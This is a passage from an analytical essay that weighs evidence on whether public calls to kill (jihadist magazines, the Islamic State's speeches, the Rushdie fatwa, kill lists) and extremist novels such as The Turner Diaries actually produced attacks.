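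Researchers disagree about how much the practical instructions in jihadist magazines mattered. Conway, Parker and Looney (2017), in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, compared 26 issues of three magazines and found that instruction was a core component of *Inspire* but not of the other two. Reed and Ingram point out that it took up only a handful of the 40 to 50 pages in an issue. They think instructions are of little use to a group until it has persuaded readers to share its worldview. *Inspire*'s editor said much the same when he mocked Western governments for worrying about the instructions, and although he had every reason to say so, the page count supports him.

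According to Reed and Ingram, al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* apparently influenced some attackers who had pledged allegiance to the rival Islamic State, including the couple who carried out the San Bernardino attack.

### Al-Adnani's speech and *Rumiyah*

On 21 September 2014, weeks after the United States stepped up its air campaign against the Islamic State, the group released a 42-minute recording by its spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani. The Los Angeles Times' *Islamic State’s taunting speech calls for killing civilians* (2014) reported that he taunted the American-led coalition and called on Muslims in the West to kill civilians. He named Americans, Europeans, Australians and Canadians as targets, and then included citizens of any country in the coalition.

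Al-Adnani added blanket permission. He told listeners not to ask anybody's advice or seek a religious ruling before attacking, and said that civilians and soldiers were equally legitimate targets. A hesitant admirer of al-Awlaki might have written to ask him whether an attack was allowed, but al-Adnani's listeners already had their answer. Al-Adnani also spoke for a self-declared caliphate, backing that al-Awlaki never had.

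At first the Islamic State did little to attack the West beyond encouraging sympathisers to do so. Hegghammer and Nesser (2015), in *Assessing the Islamic State's Commitment to Attacking the West*, examined its propaganda and its links to plots between January 2011 and June 2015. Of about 210 videos and photo montages, only five were mainly threats to America. The group's magazine *Dabiq* still presented an attack at home as second best, for people who could not emigrate to the caliphate. Hegghammer and Nesser concluded that the group was encouraging sympathisers without mounting centrally directed operations, and that plots by sympathisers now outnumbered those involving returned fighters. Oxford Analytica's *Sympathisers feed Islamic State threat to West* estimates that this encouragement had led to about two attacks a month since mid-2014, most of them small, and judges that the group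 had surpassed al-Qaeda at inciting individual jihad.

It is hard to tell how much of this rise the speech caused, because the declaration of the caliphate, the air campaign and the speech all came within three months of one another, and any of them could have moved a sympathiser to act. The broadcast calls also did not replace directed attacks for long. Gunmen and bombers sent from Syria struck Paris less than five months after Hegghammer and Nesser's data end. Hegghammer and Nesser had allowed for this possibility, noting that al-Adnani had hinted in January 2015 at something worse to come.

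In *Rumiyah*, a magazine launched in September 2016, the Islamic State stopped treating attacks at home as second best. Its earlier magazine, *Dabiq*, had strongly urged Muslims to emigrate. *Recruitment and Incitement to Violence in the Islamic State’s Online Propaganda*, a comparison of the two magazines, finds that *Rumiyah* put much less emphasis on bringing followers to the Middle East and concentrated on attacks where they lived, especially by lone actors. Unlike *Dabiq*, it also carried instructions. Reed and Ingram found little new in them, since *Inspire* had often printed similar material years earlier, but *Rumiyah* kept to simpler kinds of attack. This probably increased the number of people who could respond, but it meant asking less of each.

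### Did attackers follow the magazines?

After attacks in Berlin, London and Stockholm in 2016 and 2017, commentators noticed similarities with what *Rumiyah* had recommended. Reed and Ingram warn that such similarities are a poor basis for causal claims. Zekulin's *From Inspire to Rumiyah* (2021) compared the tactics in the jihadist magazines with 166 Islamist-inspired homegrown plots and attacks in 14 Western democracies, checking whether each tactic appeared and how long after publication. Some tactics appeared after the magazines had described them, but often only after considerable time. Zekulin concluded that the instructions did not resonate with readers when they were published.

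Comparing when magazines promoted tactics with when attackers used them is useful mainly for ruling out explanations. If magazines worked like orders, new tactics should have appeared soon after each issue, but often they appeared later or not at all. This is evidence against the idea that a propagandist can publish a method and expect volunteers to adopt it on his schedule.

The magazines may have influenced attackers even if uptake was slow. Plots are rare, so months could pass before anyone had occasion to use a particular tactic, even if readers had learned it at once. Back issues also stay in circulation, and the British cases show how long jihadists go on collecting old material. Conversely, an attacker may use a published tactic because he saw it in the news or thought of it himself, especially if the tactic is simple. A researcher cannot distinguish these possibilities using dates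 alone. That would also require knowing what each attacker had read and when, and preferably what similar people who had not read the magazines went on to do.

The design also provides little evidence of whether the magazines made people want to attack. Someone could find his reasons in *Inspire* but ignore its instructions and attack in a different way. Zekulin's comparison would not count him as having followed the magazine, even though it had achieved most of what Reed and Ingram think it was meant to do.

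### How much did al-Suri matter?

Cruickshank and Hage Ali call al-Suri the principal architect of al-Qaeda's structure and strategy after 2001. They point out that his lectures described the new model before al-Qaeda adopted it, that some of his trainees went on to recruit for the movement, and that his writings circulated widely online. They also see his model in the cells that bombed Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, which formed locally and whose members were self-selected.

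They acknowledge that they have no proof that any attacker read al-Suri, and that al-Qaeda might have developed in the same direction without him. The Madrid and London attacks also fit his model imperfectly, because both cells sought help from experienced jihadists, and the leader of the London bombers appeared in an al-Qaeda video. The Combating Terrorism Center has described how British journalists tended to attribute each new plot to al-Suri's self-starters when they knew very little about the suspects.

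Lia calls al-Suri an "architect" only in the sense that he drew up plans for others to carry out. Lia finds no hard evidence that al-Suri was involved in the attacks people have blamed on him. Shatz thinks the American army probably did more than al-Suri's plans to decentralise al-Qaeda, because it destroyed the camps and left jihadists with little choice.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Do al Qaeda Affiliates Actually Have a Plan?*, a December 2013 commentary by a long-standing critic of al-Suri, objects more bluntly that no young jihadist is likely to read and understand al-Suri's 1,600 pages. The critic adds that al-Suri's feud with bin Laden must have lost him readers inside al-Qaeda, and that his doctrine of small independent cells had little to offer affiliates that were fighting civil wars by 2013. He thinks analysts like al-Suri because al-Suri resembles them. He also predicted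 that the strategy would defeat itself. That forecast looked weaker within a year, once the Islamic State's sympathisers began to attack regularly, although frequent attacks do not show that the strategy succeeded.

The critic admits that he is partly guessing about who read what. Holbrook's British collection is firmer evidence, because none of its 1,942 publications was an original text by al-Suri. But people who owned almost nothing in Arabic were unlikely to own his book, and they could have encountered his ideas through al-Awlaki, who made similar appeals in English. The collection is therefore strong evidence that British attackers did not read al-Suri's own work, but weaker evidence about his influence on the recruiters and propagandists he meant to teach.

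Al-Suri seems to have been more an unusually good forecaster of individual attacks than their cause. Amoss and Beam had already arrived at much the same scheme because they feared informers, which suggests that movements under enough police pressure tend to find it with or without a theorist. The best argument for al-Suri's influence is that he had a worked-out justification ready when al-Qaeda lost its camps. Al-Awlaki and al-Adnani probably did far more to bring the idea to the people who acted on it.

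### Recent appeals

Islamic State media still call for individual attacks but now attach less importance to formally claiming them. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people and wounded 40 at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi, in Sydney. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Bondi Attack* describes it as the deadliest jihadist attack in a Western country since 2017. The group's weekly newsletter, *al-Naba*, took credit for inspiring the attack through its constant incitement against Jewish and Christian holidays, and said the men had "answered the call". GNET reports that the newsletter treated a formal claim as secondary because the attackers' actions made their allegiance plain, and that it praised online platforms for helping to find and inspire lone attackers.

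On 1 January 2026, *Al-Naba* called for more such attacks. Two days later, the group claimed 1,218 attacks in 14 countries for the previous year, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* (2026). Its armed branches must have carried out most of these, and lone volunteers very few. In a February address, the group's spokesman praised both lone attackers and the group's campaigns in Africa, and called for attacks on Syria's new government, according to the Counter Extremism Project.

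Some appeals are tied to an event. HSToday's *ISIS Editorial Calls For Lone Actor Attacks On FIFA World Cup Matches* (2026) describes an ISIS editorial of 18 June that urged "lone mujahideen" to attack the football World Cup, then under way in American cities. Al-Qaeda has also renewed its call for attacks in the West this year, according to Religion Watch's *Jihadist terrorism taking familiar shape, but academic researchers remain blindsided* (2026).

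The Islamic State still wants people to come to its fronts, however. A week after the World Cup editorial, *al-Naba* marked the Islamic new year by calling for migration as well as jihad, which HSToday's *ISIS Editorial Marks New Islamic Year With Call For Migration And Jihad* (2026) summarises. Al-Suri had also wanted both, and had recommended individual attacks to most sympathisers because they could not reach a front.

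## Who answers a public call to kill?

Al-Adnani told his listeners to kill almost anyone from a long list of countries, so it is hard to tell which attacks answered him and which would have happened anyway. Calls that name a victim are easier to study. People rarely try to murder translators, so when two translators of the same novel are attacked with knives within ten days, the call is the likely reason. Researchers can also estimate how many people such a call put at risk, how many attacks followed and how long after the call they came.

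### The decree against Salman Rushdie

On 14 February 1989 Iranian radio broadcast a fatwa, or religious ruling, in which Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, condemned the novelist Salman Rushdie to death. Rushdie had published *The Satanic Verses*, which many Muslims thought blasphemous, five months earlier. The fatwa also condemned every editor and publisher who knew what the book contained. The Wilson Center's *Part 1* quotes Khomeini's appeal to "all valiant Muslims wherever they may be in the world". He promised that anyone who died trying to kill them would be a martyr, and his office soon added that repentance would not save Rushdie.

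Khomeini died that June, and Iranian officials later argued that only the man who had issued the decree could withdraw it, although in Shia tradition a fatwa normally lapses when its author dies. According to the Wilson Center's *Part 2*, a timeline of the affair, Iran's foreign minister promised Britain in September 1998 that his government would neither threaten Rushdie nor help anyone who did. Ten days later some 160 members of Iran's parliament said the decree was still in force.

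Five attacks on individuals are usually traced to the decree against Salman Rushdie. In August 1989 a man blew himself up in a London hotel while preparing a bomb meant for Rushdie. Ex-Muslims of North America, an advocacy group, notes that an otherwise obscure "Organization of the Strugglers of Islam" took responsibility. In July 1991 an attacker beat and stabbed Rushdie's Italian translator, Ettore Capriolo, who survived, in his Milan apartment. Days later someone stabbed the Japanese translator, Hitoshi Igarashi, to death at his university. Igarashi is the only person covered by the decree who is known to have died because of it. In October 1993 a gunman shot the Norwegian publisher, William Nygaard, three times outside his home in Oslo, but he survived. In 2022 an attacker stabbed Rushdie himself.

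Far more people died in violence around the affair, none of them involved in publishing the novel. In July 1993 a mob in the Turkish city of Sivas set fire to a hotel where the writer Aziz Nesin was staying, after he had announced plans to publish a translation. Nesin escaped, but 37 people died. Most belonged to the Alevi religious minority, and hatred of Alevis may explain the fire just as well as the decree does. In Brussels a gunman killed an imam, who had called the decree contrary to Islamic law, and a librarian, though the motive is in doubt. Police in Mumbai shot dead a dozen demonstrators ten days after the decree was broadcast.

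### Agents or volunteers?

Some of the five attacks may not have been the work of volunteers who heard the radio, because Khomeini's government already had people who killed for it. Between 1979 and 1994 Iran's assassins targeted more than 60 dissidents and defectors abroad, and members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran backs, often supplied the gunmen or the logistics. The U.S. Department of State's *Patterns of global terrorism 1989* (1989) attributed 28 attacks that year to Iranian backing and connected most of them with either the Rushdie threat or a separate campaign against Saudi Arabia. That judgement comes from a government hostile to Iran, and the report does not give separate figures for the two.

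The evidence of state involvement is strongest for the Nygaard shooting in Oslo. Norwegian police brought charges in 2018, shortly before the time limit for prosecution expired, and Norwegian media have since identified the suspects as a Lebanese man and a former Iranian diplomat. The London bomber has a memorial in Tehran's main cemetery, which could mean that Iran sent him or that it was glad to honour a volunteer. Capriolo's attacker said he was Iranian, but that is weak evidence of state involvement. Nobody has solved Igarashi's murder.

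Probable agents, or people whose ties remain unknown, carried out the four attacks of 1989 to 1993. Many people said they would kill Rushdie, but as far as anyone knows, none of them tried. One London property developer told reporters that he would kill Rushdie on sight and invited them to take down his name and address. An association of Muslim students in Europe also offered its services.

Protection partly explains why so few people attacked Rushdie. He lived under police guard for nine years, and in the first months he and his wife moved house 56 times. The people attacked between 1991 and 1993 were much easier to find. The low number of attacks on Rushdie therefore reflects how hard he was to reach as well as how few people wanted to kill him.

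### The volunteer who came 33 years later

On 12 August 2022, Rushdie was about to speak on writers' safety at the Chautauqua Institution in western New York. Hadi Matar, a 24-year-old from New Jersey born years after the decree, walked onto the stage and slashed him 15 times, according to Michigan Public's *Man convicted in terrorism trial over the 2022 stabbing* (2026). Rushdie lost the sight in one eye. He had been living openly for two decades, and PBS reported that the police there were one state trooper and one sheriff's deputy.

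Matar told the *New York Post* from jail that Rushdie had "attacked Islam", and that he had read about two pages of the novel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts New Jersey Man of Terrorism Offenses*, he spent over a year researching the decree, including whether it was still valid. He discussed it with people in Iran, Australia and Canada, and edited videos that combined it with a 2006 speech in which Hezbollah's leader endorsed it. He travelled to Chautauqua under a false name made from the names of two Hezbollah commanders.

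He was looking for permission and found it partly in the renewals of the decree, which Iran's next supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had reaffirmed in 2017. The 33-year delay before the attack is striking, but the decree had been renewed during that time. Someone who came across it in 2020 as a forgotten ruling by a dead cleric might have reached a different conclusion about whether it was still valid.

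In February 2025, a state jury took less than two hours to find Matar guilty of attempted murder (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). He received 25 years that May. In court, he called Rushdie a hypocrite who wanted "to bully other people" (Newsday, 2025). A federal trial followed in Buffalo. Prosecutors argued that he meant to fulfil the fatwa, and the defence replied that the government did not know what was in his mind (Wawrow and Peltz, 2026, *Terrorism trial opens in stabbing of author Salman Rushdie*). On 29 July 2026, the jury convicted him on all three counts of terrorism transcending national boundaries, material support to terrorists, and attempted material support to Hezbollah. The judge set sentencing for 3 November, with a maximum of life in prison.

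The Hezbollah count may be the weakest on appeal. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that investigators found the group's materials at Matar's home, and the Justice Department also cites the conversations abroad. But the department's account of the verdict does not mention any Hezbollah member who knew what he planned. Three months earlier, the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from Buffalo, had reversed Ullah's material-support conviction because the Islamic State did not know he existed. The charges are not identical, and the government had asked for a rehearing in Ullah's case. On the public evidence, though, Matar's attack belongs near the inspired end of the scale.

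### Other lists of names

In early 2013 *Inspire* printed a "wanted" page with 11 names, including Rushdie and Stéphane Charbonnier, the editor of the French satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, which had published cartoons of Muhammad. On 7 January 2015 two brothers forced their way into the paper's offices, asked for Charbonnier by name, and killed him and 11 other people. The brothers were not strangers who had simply read the magazine, although the attack looks like the most successful response to any list discussed here. At least one of them had been with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch in 2011, two years before the list appeared, and in 2024 a Paris court sentenced another Frenchman to life in prison for his part in helping one of them join it. The branch said it had chosen the target and paid for the attack, though it may have exaggerated its role.

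Five weeks later a gunman in Copenhagen fired on a meeting attended by Lars Vilks, a Swedish cartoonist named on the same page. Vilks survived, but a film director died. The gunman had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, and he may have been copying the Paris attack more than answering *Inspire*. It is hard to attribute any attack to the list because al-Qaeda chose people whom many jihadists already wanted dead. Two men, one of them armed with an axe, had tried to attack the Danish cartoonists and Vilks years before the page appeared.

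American opponents of abortion used a similar format. In 1993 and 1994 three doctors were shot dead after activists had circulated "wanted" posters about them, although the motive for one of the killings is disputed. In 1995 a group called the American Coalition of Life Activists issued posters declaring about a dozen doctors "guilty" of crimes against humanity. It also gathered the dossiers for the Nuremberg Files, the website that Garfinkel discusses. The site named some 200 abortion providers and about as many judges, politicians and others. It printed the names of the wounded in grey and crossed out those of the dead.

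Neither the posters nor the site contained an instruction to kill. American law normally protects such speech, because the Supreme Court allows punishment for incitement only where speech is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The doctors therefore sued over threats instead. In 2002 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for them by six votes to five. The majority reasoned that, after murders had followed posters three times, a doctor who saw his own face on a poster would think he was next, and that the activists knew this. In the majority's view, the activists did not have to intend to do the shooting themselves. The dissenters disagreed, because a threat is normally a statement about what the speaker or his associates will do, and nobody had shown that the activists controlled any gunman. In 2023 the Supreme Court, in an unrelated case, required proof that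 a speaker at least recklessly disregarded how threatening his words would seem. The anti-abortion activists would probably still have been liable under that standard, given what the majority thought they knew.

The ruling also shows that a count of deaths understates the harm a list can do. The doctors who sued had not been shot, but the jury compensated them for having to buy bulletproof vests and change how they lived.

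The Islamic State's hackers named far more people. In March 2015 Junaid Hussain, a British member of the group in Syria, published the names and addresses of about 100 American military personnel, mostly from open sources. That August he released details of 1,351 government and military staff, which Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovar student in Malaysia, had stolen from an Illinois company's server. Sympathisers had published at least 19 such lists by June 2016. ICT's *Killing Lists* describes one of about 3,600 supposed members of New York's elite and another of more than 4,600 names, each with an open call for "wolves" to attack the people listed. A list of over 8,000 names followed in April 2017.

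These five lists alone contain more than 17,000 entries, presumably with some duplicates, and no killing has been traced to them. In one American case, a man told an informant that some of the addresses were near his home, and investigators thought he had probably driven past them. In another, prosecutors said a Maryland man had picked someone nearby from a list before an FBI source gave him a fake target. More often, Americans were prosecuted for reposting the lists.

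| Call | People named | Years to the end of 2026 | Known attacks | Intended targets killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decree on *The Satanic Verses*, 1989 | Rushdie, plus an uncounted group of editors and publishers | 37 | Five on individuals, one mob attack | One |
| *Inspire* list, 2013 | 11 | 13 | Two in 2015, besides Rushdie's stabbing | One |
| Early "wanted" posters, 1993–94 | Three doctors (only posters followed by a killing) | 32–33 | Three | Three |
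| "Guilty" posters and Nuremberg Files, 1995–97 | About 400 | 29–31 | At least two on abortion doctors, in 1998 and 2009, with no proven link | Two at most |
| Islamic State hackers' lists, 2015–17 | Over 17,000 entries on five lists | 9–11 | None known | None known |

The table includes the early posters because the court relied on them. All of them were followed by a doctor's death, but this reflects how they were selected. Lawyers chose them because the doctors had died, and nobody counted the posters that led to nothing.

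The other rows suggest that adding names does not add attacks. Khomeini named one famous target, and he had great religious authority and a state that kept repeating the sentence. The hackers named thousands of obscure people, and their authority was doubtful. It is unclear whether the Islamic State ever officially recognised Hussain's "Hacking Division", and its media distanced the group from some of the others. A sympathiser also had no particular reason to hate a stranger from a stolen customer database. Even a willing sympathiser still had to choose a victim, and sparing him that choice is much of the purpose of naming a target.

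### Did anyone do it for the money?

Rushdie's case is the best test of the reward's effect, because the reward changed while the target stayed the same. The 15 Khordad Foundation, an Iranian religious charity, offered money from the start. It raised its bounty to $2.5 million in 1997, $2.8 million in 1998 and $3.3 million in 2012, according to the Wilson Center, and in 2016 forty Iranian news outlets added $600,000. A hard-line student group once promised $1 billion. No known attempt on Rushdie's life followed these increases until Matar's, six years after the last one.

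There is no public evidence that any of the five attackers sought or received the reward, but this is only weak evidence that none did, since one died in the attempt and others escaped. Matar is the only one whose motives a court has examined closely, and the Justice Department's summary covers martyrs and doctrine but not payment. In 2023, while he was in jail, another Iranian foundation offered him 1,000 square metres of farmland as thanks. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch had offered $100,000 for killing Vilks in 2007, but the Copenhagen gunman supported a rival of al-Qaeda by the time he attacked, and there is no sign that he expected to collect the money.

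A public bounty is a poor way to hire a killer, who has to identify himself to claim it, get the money out of a country under sanctions and trust the people who promised it. Many Iranians believed that the Khordad foundation was bankrupt. When Iran has wanted to use money, it seems to have hired people privately. In March 2025 a New York jury convicted two members of a Russian criminal network over a plot to kill the Iranian dissident Masih Alinejad. Prosecutors said Iran had offered $500,000 for the killing. That plot also failed, but the gunman had someone to deal with. A bounty probably does more to advertise that the death sentence still stands than to attract anyone who wants the money.

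### Decrees against presidents and prime ministers

In June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran, Grand Ayatollah Naser Makarem Shirazi ruled that anyone who threatened Iran's supreme leader was an enemy of God, and that Muslims should make such enemies regret it. He was answering a question about the American president and Israeli leaders, so the press reported a fatwa against Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu. The ruling was vaguer than Khomeini's, which ordered a killing outright. Iran's president denied that it was a threat to Trump, while an Iranian website claimed to be raising tens of millions of dollars for Trump's death.

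Rushdie's case suggests that less than two years is too short to judge the response to this decree. Heads of government are also far better guarded than novelists. If an attack did occur, it would be hard to attribute to the decree because both leaders have many enemies. In November 2024, before the decree was issued, American prosecutors charged a man in Tehran with taking an assignment from Iran's Revolutionary Guards to plan Trump's murder.

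### "Stochastic terrorism"

Writers often describe such calls as "stochastic terrorism", a phrase that an anonymous American blogger popularised in 2011. It means the use of mass media to provoke attacks that are statistically predictable, although nobody can say who will commit them or when. If *N* people hear a call and each has a tiny independent chance *p* of acting on it in a given year, the expected number of attacks that year is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*Np*). The victim can therefore have good reason to be afraid even though almost no listener acts. With a billion listeners and a chance of one in ten billion each, the probability of an attack is about 10 per cent in any one year and about 96 per cent over 33 years.

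The usual objection to the theory is that it is hard to falsify. An attack counts as confirmation, but the absence of one doesn't count against the theory, because it predicts only a probability. The two known attempts on Rushdie's own life in almost 38 years are statistically compatible with anything from one attempt every 150 years or so to one every five. The model also assumes that the attackers are independent volunteers, but the 1989 attempt may well have been an Iranian operation. Since even the best-documented call of its kind gives such an imprecise rate, estimates for vaguer calls are of little use.

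Most uses of the phrase concern vaguer calls. Critics apply it to politicians and broadcasters who demonise a group without asking anybody to attack it. These cases have no named victim and often no agreed starting point, so the accuser can decide after each attack whether it counts.

The claim is testable if it means that people named in a call will suffer more attacks than similar people who were not named. The Rushdie decree clearly supports it, because people very rarely stab or shoot the translators and publishers of other difficult novels. The *Inspire* list is harder to judge, since its 11 people were already in danger. The hackers' lists have not supported the claim so far. They were explicit and reached their intended audience, but the people on them seem to have been about as safe as their neighbours.

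## Can a novel set off violence?

Khomeini and the Islamic State's hackers told their followers whom to kill, while William Pierce, who led the neo-Nazi National Alliance, gave his followers a novel. *The Turner Diaries* ran as a serial in the group's newspaper from 1975 and came out as a book in 1978, under the pen name Andrew Macdonald. "It's clearly not a blueprint or a plan," Pierce said in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Diaries’*. But *The Turner Legacy* (Berger, 2016) ties the novel to at least 200 murders, including 168 in the Oklahoma City bombing.

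### What a story adds to an argument

Earl Turner, the diarist, is a 35-year-old engineer who goes underground when the American government confiscates private guns. He joins the Organization, which funds its war with robberies and counterfeit money, then bombs FBI headquarters. Its secret elite, the Order, admits him. He breaks an oath by letting the police take him alive, and the Order sentences him to a suicide mission against the Pentagon. In an epilogue, a future historian says that Turner's death turned the war in the Organization's favor and that the victors then killed every non-white person on earth.

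Pierce barely characterises Turner, so readers can easily imagine themselves in his place. The plot gives them a series of acts to follow, starting with small crimes. The gun raids make the violence look like self-defence, and the historian assures readers that it will work.

The novel contains very little argument. Turner reads a book that makes everything clear to him, but Pierce never reveals what it says. Berger thinks this vagueness was deliberate, because it lets racists of any faction, or none, supply their own beliefs. Pierce concentrated on shaming "talkers", people who share Turner's views but do nothing. In Berger's model of radicalisation, a person who has already joined a cause asks himself whether he is doing enough for it, and Berger thinks the novel has its effect at that stage. If so, it creates few new racists but may push some existing ones to act.

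Pierce also had the Organization's first attacks rouse nobody, which Turner complains about bitterly. A reader who sees a real attack achieve nothing can therefore treat it as an early setback like those in the novel. It is much harder for events to contradict a story than the claims in Beam's essay on leaderless resistance.

### The Order

Robert Mathews, a National Alliance member who knew Pierce, founded his own group in autumn 1983. He called it first the Organization and then the Order. According to Berger, he kept scores of copies of the novel to hand out, and members called it their "Bible".

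Like Turner's cell, they began by stealing. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Yarbrough* (1988) sets out the crimes in order. They first robbed a pornographic bookshop in Spokane, which brought in little. They then tried counterfeiting, but dropped it when police caught one of them passing fake notes, and moved on to banks and armoured cars. One armoured-car robbery in March 1984 brought in $39,000. Another that July, aided by information from a sympathetic employee of the security company, brought in about $3.6 million. Prosecutors said members drew salaries of $20,000 a year plus bonuses, according to Trippett's *Order in Court* (1985). The group also attacked a synagogue in Boise, murdered the Denver radio host Alan Berg, and killed a man on their own side whom they suspected of informing.

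Wayne Manis, an FBI agent working alone in northern Idaho, began connecting the crimes in early 1984 and got approval for a full investigation in July. In October agents raided a member's home and found the gun that had killed Berg. They also arrested Thomas Martinez, whom Mathews had recruited by giving him the novel. The Seattle Times' *Death Of The Order* (1994) says that Martinez, facing counterfeiting charges, agreed to inform. In December about 150 agents went to Whidbey Island, near Seattle, where Mathews was hiding. He held them off until one of their flares set the house on fire, and he died inside.

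In the novel, Turner's comrades swear to die before the police can capture them, but twelve of Mathews's comrades pleaded guilty before trial, and many members of his group testified against the rest.

People who investigated the group disagree on how far the novel guided it. A retired agent told CNN (2017) that the group followed it "like a map", while Berger thinks the robberies followed it only very loosely. The Ninth Circuit, summarising the testimony of more than a hundred witnesses, explained how the group began without mentioning the novel. The founders came from the Klan, the National Alliance and a racist religious movement called Christian Identity, and they wanted action. Many armed groups that had never heard of Pierce have also robbed banks. The novel certainly gave Mathews a name for his group and a recruiting tool, and probably his idea of how a revolution starts, but he found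 his men and most of their grievances in the existing movement.

Pierce later held Mathews up as an example, but he also told the Los Angeles Times that Mathews had "misread the climate of the country". Pierce had written a call for immediate action and could not control when readers acted on it.

### Timothy McVeigh

McVeigh found the novel in the mid-1980s through a magazine advertisement that asked readers what they would do if the government came for their guns. He gave copies to friends, carried one in his army pack until he was ordered to stop, and later sold it at gun shows. In testimony posted by the University of Texas School of Law (2017), Michael Fortier, the army friend who knew about the bombing in advance, confirmed under cross-examination that McVeigh had given him a copy. When police arrested McVeigh in April 1995, they found photocopied pages of the novel in his car. He had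 highlighted a passage in which the psychological impact of attacks matters more than their casualties.

McVeigh's attack closely resembled the bombing of FBI headquarters in the novel. At his trial in 1997, the prosecutor called the book a blueprint, according to Bruce Hoffman and Jacob Ware, terrorism researchers writing for ICCT, a think tank in The Hague. McVeigh's lawyer replied that the novel had sold 200,000 copies, The Spokesman-Review reported.

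Pierce blamed Waco, the 1993 siege in Texas in which 76 people died when the FBI moved in on a religious sect. This is a serious rival explanation, because McVeigh bombed the building on the second anniversary of the deaths and kept cuttings about Waco in the same envelope as the pages from the novel. His lawyers argued on appeal that the trial judge should have admitted evidence that his beliefs about Waco were reasonable (Tenth Circuit, 1998).

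McVeigh had owned the novel for years before Waco without attacking anybody, so the book was not enough by itself. Anger about Waco was not enough either, since a great many Americans were furious about it and hardly any of them bombed anything. I think Waco gave him the reason to respond, and the novel gave him an idea of what a response should look like and what it would achieve. Reed and Ingram similarly argue that McVeigh took a worldview from the book as well as practical guidance.

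### Berger's count

Berger links the novel to at least 40 terrorist attacks and hate crimes. He lists 15 perpetrators or groups, and the deaths he gives for them total 200. He worked from press reports and did not say how much evidence a link required. In practice, he counted a case if reporters had written that a perpetrator read, owned or promoted the book. The evidence therefore varies a good deal between entries.

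| Evidence that Berger reports | Entries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers borrowed names or methods from the novel | 3 | 171 |
| An attacker invoked it, or reports say it drew him in or changed him | 4 | 8 |
| Attackers read, owned or praised it | 7 | 20 |
| No direct evidence of influence | 1 | 1 |

The last row lists the murder of the British politician Jo Cox in 2016. Her killer had ordered National Alliance literature, but Berger knew of no direct evidence that this novel influenced him.

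Without Oklahoma City, the total falls to 32 deaths in more than thirty years. A single decision about which attacks to include can also change the total considerably. Berger left out the Norwegian attacks of 2011, which killed 77 people, because the killer's manifesto did not refer to the novel and the link was speculative. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries’ Ties to Extremists* includes them and reaches 248 deaths from just three attacks.

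Berger acknowledges that his sources are biased. Reporters knew to look for this book after 1995, which inflates its apparent influence compared with other books. But many hate crimes get little coverage, so he thinks the absolute number is too low. He is right about the number of attackers who had read the novel, but it is less clear that the number influenced by it is also too low.

### *Hunter*

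Pierce's second novel, *Hunter* (1989), opens with Oscar Yeager, a Vietnam veteran, working alone. He murders interracial couples and then moves on to more ambitious assassinations. After the Order's collapse, a lone killer had an obvious appeal because he has no comrades who can testify against him. Pierce dedicated the book to his real-life model, Joseph Paul Franklin, who had murdered interracial couples and others between 1977 and 1980.

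Pierce opposed leaderless resistance, and *Hunter* does not mean he came to support it. Its protagonist, Yeager, starts alone but ends up joining forces with a white nationalist organisation. According to Berger, the National Alliance hoped the book would repeat the success of Pierce's first novel, *The Turner Diaries*.

Several attackers on Berger's list had read or owned *Hunter*. The closest match is a man who shot immigrants and their friends in Sweden in 2009 and 2010, killing three. But *The Turner Diaries* had drawn him in first, and the others had come across that book too. There is no good evidence that *Hunter* led anyone to become violent. *The Turner Diaries* depicts cells under a central command, and Berger thinks Pierce meant to promote groups. Yet Berger links the book to at least nine lone actors after 1997 and only one small cell.

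### Two novels from other traditions

Nikolai Chernyshevsky wrote *What Is to Be Done?* in a St Petersburg prison, and the censors let a magazine print it in 1863. Most of the novel is about a young woman who escapes her family and sets up a sewing cooperative. A revolutionary called Rakhmetov, who appears briefly, lives without comforts and sleeps on nails to test himself. Because of the censors, Chernyshevsky could only hint at what Rakhmetov was preparing for.

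Young Russians copied both characters. They founded cooperatives and communes, and some tried to live like Rakhmetov. Nikolai Ishutin's circle in Moscow did both, and in 1866 a member, his cousin Dmitry Karakozov, shot at Tsar Alexander II and missed. Chernyshevsky had shown his readers a kind of person to become, but nobody in the novel shoots at a tsar, and readers decided for themselves what such a person would do.

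Lenin read the novel twice. Nikolai Valentinov, who knew him in Geneva, recalled Lenin saying that it had made no impression on him at about 14. In 1887 the government hanged Lenin's elder brother for plotting to kill Alexander III. Lenin went back to the novel because his brother had loved it, and this time it affected him profoundly. If Valentinov remembered correctly, the execution, along with a few more years of age, is the likely reason for the difference. McVeigh's case is somewhat similar, since he also had his book before he developed his grievance.

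Edward Abbey's *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975) follows four people who sabotage construction machinery in the American Southwest and dream of destroying the Glen Canyon Dam. Dave Foreman and a few friends founded the environmental group Earth First! in 1980, and its members called sabotage "monkeywrenching". In spring 1981 they unrolled a long strip of black plastic down the face of the Glen Canyon Dam to look like a crack, and Abbey came to speak.

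Abbey's heroes try not to hurt people, and Foreman made the same rule for monkeywrenching. Readers may copy a story's limits as well as its methods, or people who did not want to kill anyone may simply have preferred a novel whose heroes felt the same way. Before Abbey's book came out, a Tucson group called the Eco-Raiders was already cutting down billboards and damaging developers' property. So saboteurs also influenced the novelist, at least to some extent, as Franklin had influenced Pierce.

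### Did the story change the plan?

Pierce said *The Turner Diaries* had sold 185,000 copies by 1995, but nobody could verify that figure. Hoffman and Ware put total sales at between 200,000 and 500,000. Berger's 15 entries cover perhaps 60 people, counting everyone prosecuted as a member of the Order, or roughly one attacker for every 3,000 to 8,000 copies sold. This ratio is crude because people pass copies around and the text has long been free online, but nearly all readers clearly harm nobody.

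McVeigh's lawyer was making that point, but it does not settle the matter, because a cause can be real and still rarely produce its effect. The better test is whether readers attack more often than similar people who never read the book. That comparison is hard to make because of who chose to read it. In the novel's early years, people mostly had to order it from the National Alliance or find it at a gun show, so its buyers were unusual before they read it.

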